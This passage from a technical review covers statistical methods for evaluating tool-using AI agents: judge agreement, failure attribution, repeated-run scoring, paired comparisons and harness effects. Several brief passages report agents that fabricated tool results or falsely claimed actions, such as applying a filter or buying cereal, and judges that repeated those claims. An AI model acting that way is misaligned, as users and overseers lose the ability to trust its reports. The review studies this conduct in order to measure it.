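|---|---|---|
| **Judge: fabricated** | 2 | 4 |
| **Judge: not fabricated** | 6 | 88 |

They agree on 90 runs, but the judge caught only two of the eight fabrications, and four of its six flags were wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.06 × 0.08 + 0.94 × 0.92 = 0.87, so κ is 0.23. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the person on 92 runs but have a κ of zero. If both had called half the runs fabricated, 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80.

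In its abstract, *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) cites agreement above 90% as evidence of reliable grading. Readers can't interpret that figure without knowing how often each verdict occurred.

Rare errors also make recall hard to measure. If a grader catches two of eight fabrications, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 7% to 59%. An evaluator can narrow this interval by labelling more runs that are likely to contain fabrications, such as those with partial data, and then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

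### When the human labels are wrong

Kappa measures agreement with people, who may lack the information to judge correctly. This happened with AgentProp-Bench, a benchmark of simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Its original paper, *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026), compared graders with human labels. The rewritten version, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), replaced those labels with a program that recomputes the correct tool results and checks the calls, their arguments, the final records and the values in the answer.

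Three annotators labelled 100 runs and agreed closely with one another (κ = 0.877). The program could check 85 of these runs, and its verdict differed from the annotators' majority on 18. The recomputed results supported the program's verdict in 16 of those cases, and the other two were ambiguous. The annotators saw only reference texts such as "Event deleted", which describe the task without giving the answer. In eight of the 18 runs, the agent described a plausible result without calling any tool.

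Model judges had the same reference texts, and their agreement with the annotators ranged from κ = 0.21 to 0.72, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. The choice of grader also changed the measured effect of a fault. When Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong but valid value, the error rate rose by 22.0 percentage points when graded by the program, but by only 2.5 points when a panel of three model judges graded the same runs.

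The program is also an imperfect standard. Gurram developed it while inspecting some of the same data, and one person settled the 18 disputes. The benchmark's stored solutions contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, so the program worked out the right calls from the request.

### Agent GPA

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* divides grading among seven model judges, each with its own instructions. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Researchers at the data company Snowflake worked with 117 runs from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a collection of agent runs in which people marked the errors. They used 58 for development and 59 for testing the judges. The test runs contained 281 errors, and an error could belong to more than one category.

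| Judge | What it checks | Test errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Fulfillment | The outcome meets the user's goal | – | – | – |
| Plan Quality | The plan suits the goal and wastes no steps | 15 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Plan Adherence | The actions follow the plan | 64 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Logical Consistency | Each step follows from earlier information and instructions | 140 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
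| Execution Efficiency | The run has no redundant actions | 119 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Tool Selection | The agent picks the best tool for each subtask | 104 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Tool Calling | The arguments are valid and the agent reads the results correctly | 128 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Together, the specialised judges caught 267 of the 281 errors (95%). TRAIL's single judge caught 154 (55%), even with a description of how the agent worked. The group also pointed to the right step for 241 errors, compared with 138 for the single judge.

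People decided whether a judge's comments counted as catching each error, so the judge's measured recall depends on how generous they were. The later version of the paper also used an automated checker. With the same instructions, the Tool Calling judge's recall was 96.9% when people checked its comments and 78.6% when the automated checker did.

The Plan Quality judge is much weaker than the overall result suggests. Its precision and recall imply that only 10 of the 27 errors it flagged were plan errors, and that it missed five other plan errors. Its accuracy was 92%, but a judge that never flagged a plan would have scored 95%.

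The published accuracy is possible only if all 27 flags fell on the 281 marked errors, so the 17 wrong flags apparently fell on real errors that the annotators had put in another category. A developer who trusted the judge might rewrite a sound plan when the real problem was a bad tool call. In the later version, the researchers argue that precision looks too low because TRAIL's annotators missed some errors, but that can't explain wrong flags on errors the annotators did mark.

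Because there were so few plan errors, the 95% interval for the judge's precision runs from 22% to 56%. The judge's flags can help a developer choose which plans to read, but they are a poor basis for ranking agents by plan quality.

The researchers also ran each judge five times on the same runs. The Execution Efficiency judge was the most consistent (Krippendorff's α = 0.934, where 1 is perfect agreement), but its three-level scores matched a person's on only 36% of the test runs, so a judge's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate.

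### Long trajectories

When TRAIL appeared in 2025, the best model scored 11% at finding and classifying the errors in a run. Newer models still do badly if they have to read the whole run at once. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 gave both the right step and the right type for 14.6% of the errors it reported in research tasks. In the longer coding runs, the figure was 1.4%, and nearly a quarter of those runs were too long for the model's input.

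The same model did far better, scoring 61.6% and 63.8%, when it graded each step separately and a second set of checks covered the whole run. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their measure also counts only the errors that the judge reported, so it doesn't show how many the judge missed.

Checking steps one at a time can also miss problems that are visible only across several steps. In one run, it found a badly formatted call and an invented answer but missed the poor searches and wasted effort.

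### Judges that believe the agent

None of the 12 model judges in AgentRewardBench had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. In one of these runs, the agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it hadn't, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the agent put a box of cereal in the shopping cart and stopped, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought the cereal.

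These judges are old, and a newer test found no such effect. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave judges of coding tasks the agent's final message in a random half of cases. Seeing the message didn't measurably change how often they accepted a failed patch. Those judges could also read the patch, though, while a judge of a web agent may see little except the agent's account of what it did.

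Some judges can inspect the environment themselves, so there is no need to trust the agent. Even then, the evaluator should compare recorded verdicts with the judge's reasoning. *AJ-Bench* (2026) describes a judge that correctly found the agent hadn't created a required file, but the recorded verdict was a pass.

Li also found that judges wrongly accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. If an agent's true success rate is p, the rate a judge reports is

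judged success = p × (share of successes it passes) + (1 − p) × (share of failures it passes)

Suppose two versions of an agent both succeed half the time, and the judge passes 90% of their successes. If it also passes 20% of the old version's failures but 30% of the new version's, the measured success rates will be 55% and 60%, a false improvement of five points. Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one can increase the error in the comparison. In Li's data, it raised that error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The labelled sample should therefore include runs from every version being compared.

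### Finding the step that caused a failure

An agent's error may not cause a failure until many steps later. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of films at step 12, makes the decisive error at step 16 by misreading the table, and gives the wrong count at step 19.

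Their method first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones. A model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and picks the decisive one. These are the shares of runs in which it named the exact step, across three models:

| Failed runs | Judge that reads the whole run once | DeFA |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | 15–18% | 49–53% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs with injected errors | 68–72% | 76–80% |

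The higher scores on injected errors suggest that they may be easier to find than natural ones, although the two sets differ in other ways. More computing alone doesn't close the gap. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the majority vote of 40 answers from a plain judge was right in only 29.6% of runs.

A grader can also identify the right step but give the wrong explanation. In *TrajAudit* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found the faulty step in 55.9% of coding runs, the best result of any model tested, but its explanation was right in only 45.9%.

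These figures should be compared with a simple guess. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), always choosing the first step would find 68.1% of first errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o judge never named the exact step with the error in 143 TRAIL runs, while always choosing the middle step was right in 10% of the research runs and 3% of the coding runs.

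DeFA reasons about what a correction would have changed but doesn't test the correction. In a simulated environment, an evaluator can restore the records to their state before the suspected step, substitute the right action and let the agent continue several times. If most of those runs succeed, and most runs that repeat the original action fail, the diagnosis is probably right.

### Judging without a reference path

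A judge with no reference path has to decide from the request and tool descriptions whether each call made sense. On the hard requests in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges without the correct answer levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy, whatever their size. Detailed scoring instructions helped by up to 6.5 points. A reference sometimes reduced agreement, although it clearly helped the judge in the Agent Planning Benchmark.

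Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, give the judge an organised record of what the agent has learned. After each call, their method, TRACE, adds the tool, its input and its output to an "evidence bank". The judge then scores three things:

- **Efficiency** is the share of the collected evidence that the final answer needs. The method calculates it only for correct answers.
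- **Hallucination** is the share of steps in which the agent's reasoning goes beyond the evidence collected so far.
- **Adaptivity** is the share of tool failures after which the agent acknowledges the problem and tries a sensible alternative.

Suppose a customer asks only how much her refund would be in euros. An agent that calls `get_order`, `get_payment`, `convert_currency` and `get_order_status` scores 3/4 for efficiency, because the delivery status is irrelevant. An agent that finds the charge through her account needs all four of its calls, so it scores 1. TRACE therefore accepts both routes, but its efficiency score doesn't show that the account route is one call longer than necessary.

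To test the method, Kim and colleagues inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported reasoning and tool failures into correct runs. The evidence bank raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at spotting unnecessary steps from 86.1% to 94.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 55.7% to 70.5%. Claude's accuracy didn't improve on a second dataset. The mistakes agents make on their own may also be subtler than inserted ones.

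The scores can distinguish between agents with similar accuracy. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini were both about 53% accurate, but GPT-4.1 adapted to 81% of tool failures and o3-mini to 63%.

TRACE is less suitable for silent faults, because its evidence bank treats every tool result as a fact. If `convert_currency` returns −€108, an agent that repeats the figure has evidence for it. An agent that corrects an outdated population figure from memory would count as hallucinating. The efficiency score also suits question answering better than tasks that change records, because no answer depends on the output of `send_email`.

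### Favour towards related models

Kim and colleagues had four models judge each agent, and the scores show why it is hard to tell favouritism from leniency. Llama-3.3-70B gave the smaller Llama-3.1-8B a score of 0.95 for avoiding hallucination, while the other three judges gave it 0.68 to 0.84. The higher score could reflect favouritism towards a related model, but Llama-3.3-70B also gave the unrelated Qwen-7B 0.96, above the other judges' 0.83 to 0.94, so it may simply be a lenient judge.

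Gurram found no general tendency for judges to favour models from their own company. GPT-4o graded its own runs somewhat more leniently, but the sample had only 50 of them. An evaluator can test for favouritism by taking runs that a program or a person has marked as failures and comparing how often each judge passes failures from its own model family and from other families. If one judge passes 30% of the failures from its own family and 15% of the rest, while an unrelated judge passes 15% of both groups, general leniency can't explain the difference.

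## Repeating runs and comparing agents fairly

One run per task isn't a good measure of an agent, even with a perfect grader, because the same agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of the same coding evaluation with GLM-5.1. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some repeats and failed in others.

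Averages can also vary more than this. Woo and colleagues cite a study in which single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight agents attempted the same programming tasks in three rounds. The top two agents and the last kept their ranks in every round, while agents with similar scores swapped ranks.

Reporting only the best run hides this variation and inflates the score. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared the best of four runs with the average of four and found a gap in all 76 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The gap reached 19.4 points for one agent on a set of software bugs.

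### Passing once and passing every time

Two scores summarise k independent runs of a task that the agent passes with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k pass. pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with reliable tests. pass^k suits the refund agent, because each customer gets only one run.

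If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The chance of at least one success in eight runs is 99.999999%.

The formulas apply to a single task, so the evaluator has to calculate each task's score and then average the scores. An agent that always passes 90% of the tasks and never passes the rest also has an average success rate of 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% instead of 43%.

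In practice, p is unknown. If a task has c successes in n runs, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 0.20. The estimate is rough for one task, but the errors average out over many tasks. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work on business software, uses five runs per task and k = 5, so its score is the share of tasks the agent solved all five times.

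The gap between two agents can depend on how they are scored. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54.2% of 48 analytical tasks at least once in three attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43.8%. They solved 31.2% and 29.2% of the tasks on all three attempts, a difference of one task.

### Consistency among newer models

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The first version, in November, covered 53,100 runs of 12 models. The December revision covers 84,600 runs of 19 models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts each. A run passes only if it meets every requirement.

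| Model | Passed a single attempt | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% |
| Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% |
| All models and harnesses | 42.9% | 26.5% |

GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1% of cases and all three in about 49%. In 26.3% of cases, the result changed from one attempt to the next. If every attempt had the same 62.5% chance of passing, Astra would pass at least once in 95% of cases and all three times in 24%. The real figures are closer together because the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others.

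Some of those changes may come from the grader. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, points out that the judge graded each run only once. On a task with eight requirements, a judge that wrongly failed 2% of requirements would fail about 15% of perfect runs. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with people on 89.9% of 278 individual requirements, but nobody compared its verdicts on whole runs with people's.

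The strict rule also affects what the scores mean. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 runs chose the right place, but 518 failed only because the agent didn't name the files it relied on in its answer.

### More runs or more tasks

The share of cases with mixed results shows how much an evaluator gains from repeats. For a task with success probability p, three attempts disagree with probability 3p(1 − p), so dividing Astra's 26.3% by three gives an average run-to-run variance of 0.088. The total variance of a single result is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. The other 0.147 comes mostly from differences between tasks, though part of it reflects the different harnesses and effort settings. For an average score,

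variance = (task variance + run variance / runs per task) / number of tasks

With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.8 points for one run per task and 4.2 for three. Running 300 different tasks once each would reduce it to 2.8 with the same 300 runs. Adding tasks is therefore better than repeating runs if the evaluator can build them. *SudoBench* (2026) also found that the choice of scenarios was a larger source of uncertainty than variation between runs. Its single-run scores differed from the five-run average by 3.0 points on average.

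Measuring pass^k still requires repeated runs. Repeats also help more when two agents attempt the same tasks, because much of the variation between tasks then cancels out.

### A paired comparison

Suppose agents A and B each attempt 200 tasks with an injected fault, and both encounter the fault every time. A recovers on 120 tasks and B on 134, a gap of 7 percentage points.

| | B recovers | B doesn't recover |
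|---|---|---|
| **A recovers** | 98 | 22 |
| **A doesn't recover** | 36 | 44 |

Only the 58 tasks on which the agents differ show which one is better. If they were equally good, those tasks should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

z = (36 − 22) / √(36 + 22) = 1.84

A test that ignores the pairing compares the two rates as if each agent had attempted different tasks:

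z = (0.67 − 0.60) / √(0.67 × 0.33/200 + 0.60 × 0.40/200) = 1.46

By convention, a difference is clear if z is at least 1.96. If the agents were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time by the paired test and 14% by the unpaired one. The paired 95% interval for B's advantage runs from −0.4 to 14.4 points. B is probably better, but the 7-point gap is not yet clear.

The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap is roughly

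n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of tasks on which the agents differ and δ is the gap. With d = 0.29 and δ = 0.07, that is about 465 tasks. If each agent attempted different tasks, each would need about 740.

Very small leads can't pass the test. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash finished five tasks ahead of Claude Opus 5, out of 555. Even if the two models had differed on only those five tasks, with even odds on each, one model would win all five 6% of the time. The researchers ran two more rounds to see whether the order would hold.

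### Runs that belong together

These tests assume that each task adds independent evidence. Suppose instead that the 200 tasks come from 40 customers with five orders each. An agent that misreads a customer's account may fail all five of that customer's tasks. If results for the same customer have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 tasks provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones (200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3)).

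A bootstrap can allow for this. The evaluator draws 40 customers at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps every run by both agents for each customer drawn. The evaluator calculates the gap between the agents, then repeats the process several thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the gaps. If the tasks are unrelated but each has several runs, the evaluator draws whole tasks instead.

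Woo and colleagues needed this method when they compared two ways of presenting an error in real coding sessions. They had 90 test items for each, but these came from only 19 model messages in six sessions. Drawing whole messages gave an advantage of 4.4 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (interval −9.7 to 14.3) and 12.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B (interval 4.0 to 20.2). The second result was still fragile, since leaving out one session could raise its p-value to 0.077.

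### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed twelve metrics to describe what an average success rate leaves out.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when interfaces and data formats change, and when the request has new wording |
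| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence separates successes from failures, and a combined measure called the Brier score |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent obeys the rules, and how serious its violations are |

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the observed success rate. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Five successes and five failures both score 1, because the metric measures only how consistent the outcomes are.

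The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model ran five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench. Results varied between runs even though the researchers turned off random word choice wherever the model allowed it. They calculated overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and scored safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

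Researchers have concluded that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. On the current version of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The scales exaggerate the contrast, since even the least accurate agent scores 0.69 for reliability. Compared with that agent, the most accurate one is 76% closer to a perfect score in accuracy and 52% closer in reliability. But about four-fifths of the reliability gain comes from predictability, which tends to rise with accuracy when an agent is usually confident. Consistency and robustness are only slightly higher (0.77 compared with 0.72, and 0.97 compared with 0.92). The conclusion therefore holds best for consistency.

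Thirteen of the 15 agents tested by Rabanser and colleagues scored at least 0.92 for robustness to faults. These scores aren't directly comparable with the large drops in ToolMaze because the two tests use different faults. Rabanser and colleagues injected API, login and tool-call failures with a probability of 20%, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would notice a plausible wrong value. They also used only one harness per benchmark.

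Princeton University has corrected several errors since the first version. The old consistency formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in an input file or on websites that copied the benchmark, and a missing software component made agents fail every spreadsheet task. These GAIA problems came from the harness but changed the scores credited to the models.

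### The harness is part of the agent

The ShellBench results show how much a model's score can depend on its harness. These are pass rates for single attempts, in percent:

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |

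Astra beats Fable by 4.7 points in Codex but loses by 7.6 in Claude Code, so a test in one harness can't establish which model is better in general. Across 18 models, the typical spread was 47.9 points between models in the same harness and 8.3 points between harnesses for the same model. Among the five best models, the spread was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses, so someone choosing among leading models should compare harnesses too. This doesn't prove that the harness matters more at the top, because picking the five highest scores guarantees a narrow spread between models.

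Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are similarly capable. *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness helped about as much as choosing the best model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, tested two models with three harnesses and found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

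Effort settings also affect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's ShellBench score rose from 50.5% at the lowest setting to 66.4% at the highest, where it was the best of all 19 models. Koc and colleagues don't provide a complete list of the accepted runs, so outsiders can't yet check how the team handled retries and technical failures or calculate uncertainty intervals for these differences.

### The same error in a different place

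Where a harness puts an error message can affect how well an agent recovers. Woo and colleagues studied this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they gave models the same sentence of advice either at the end of the tool's result or in a user message that also restated the error. The user message led to better next actions in four of six models, and no model did significantly worse.

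Removing the failed call from the conversation could be harmful, though. With the original message, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases after an error it couldn't fix. It stopped in only 2% when the harness deleted the failed call and put a note in the earlier user message. When the harness kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, the model stopped every time.

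The researchers' recovery layer, which sits in the software that runs the model, uses that last form. Its gains of 14.2 and 10.5 points on ToolMaze's explicit errors came mostly after temporary errors. Qwen3-8B's pass rate on runs with temporary errors, for example, rose from 3% to 43%. On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the layer made no measurable improvement, with changes of −1.1 and +0.5 points. Loud/Quiet scores the final state after several turns, so one better decision may not change the result. The layer also gave no advice about missing tools, one of the main faults Loud/Quiet tests.

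Even on ToolMaze, the layer recognised the error and gave the right advice in only 29.8% of cases. A harness given the type of each fault in advance scored 16.8 to 18.5 points higher. The program that serves the model can also change the results, even in runs without faults. Llama-3.3-70B passed 82% of fault-free ToolMaze runs in the researchers' own software and 24% in llama.cpp, a popular alternative.

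### Recovery built into the harness

A harness can also choose how to recover from a failure. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tested one that classifies each failure, selects a matching response and checks the result. On 100 simulated tasks at several fault rates, it completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for starting again with a new plan.

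These averages include many runs that no fault interrupted. The published rates imply that self-healing recovered about 96% of the interrupted runs and retries about 81%. Self-healing kept its advantage when each method was allowed only one recovery attempt, so the number of attempts doesn't fully explain it. With one attempt, self-healing succeeded in 94.0% of runs, replanning in 88.2% and retries in 85.3%. With five attempts, all three exceeded 99%.

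The researchers describe the faults as matched, but the random seed for each fault depended partly on the method under test, a flaw other evaluators can avoid. When tools returned plausible wrong values, five methods with no way to detect them scored from 82.4% to 86.8%. With identical faults, they should have scored nearly the same. The difference in rescued runs is too large for this flaw to explain, but smaller gaps in the study could be due to chance.

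The main test also used fixed rules instead of a language model. In a small check with a live model, all three methods completed all of their runs, 90 in total. The study therefore supports matching the response to the fault, but it doesn't show that self-healing improves the success rate of a real agent.

### What a report must state

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and reporting each metric separately. It also asks for the frequency and severity of errors and the completeness of each run's record. For a comparison of recovery, readers need at least the following:

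| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier, provider, dates of the runs and effort setting |
| Harness | Name, version, settings and the software that serves the model |
| Prompts | Full instructions, tool descriptions and error messages, including any warning that tools may fail |
| Built-in retries | How often the harness repeats a failed call, and whether the model sees each failure |
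| Step limits | The maximum number of calls or turns, and how many runs reached it |
| Exposure | How many runs met the fault, and the results for those runs and for all runs |
| Number of runs | Tasks, runs per task, and every excluded run with the reason |
| Intervals | The interval for each difference, and whether the evaluator resampled runs, tasks or customers |
| Cost | Tokens, prices and their date, with the cost per attempt and per success |

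Cost per success can change which model to choose. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had scores about one point apart, but an attempt cost an estimated $1.10 with Astra and $0.19 with Sol. Dividing by their pass rates gives $1.76 and $0.31 per success.
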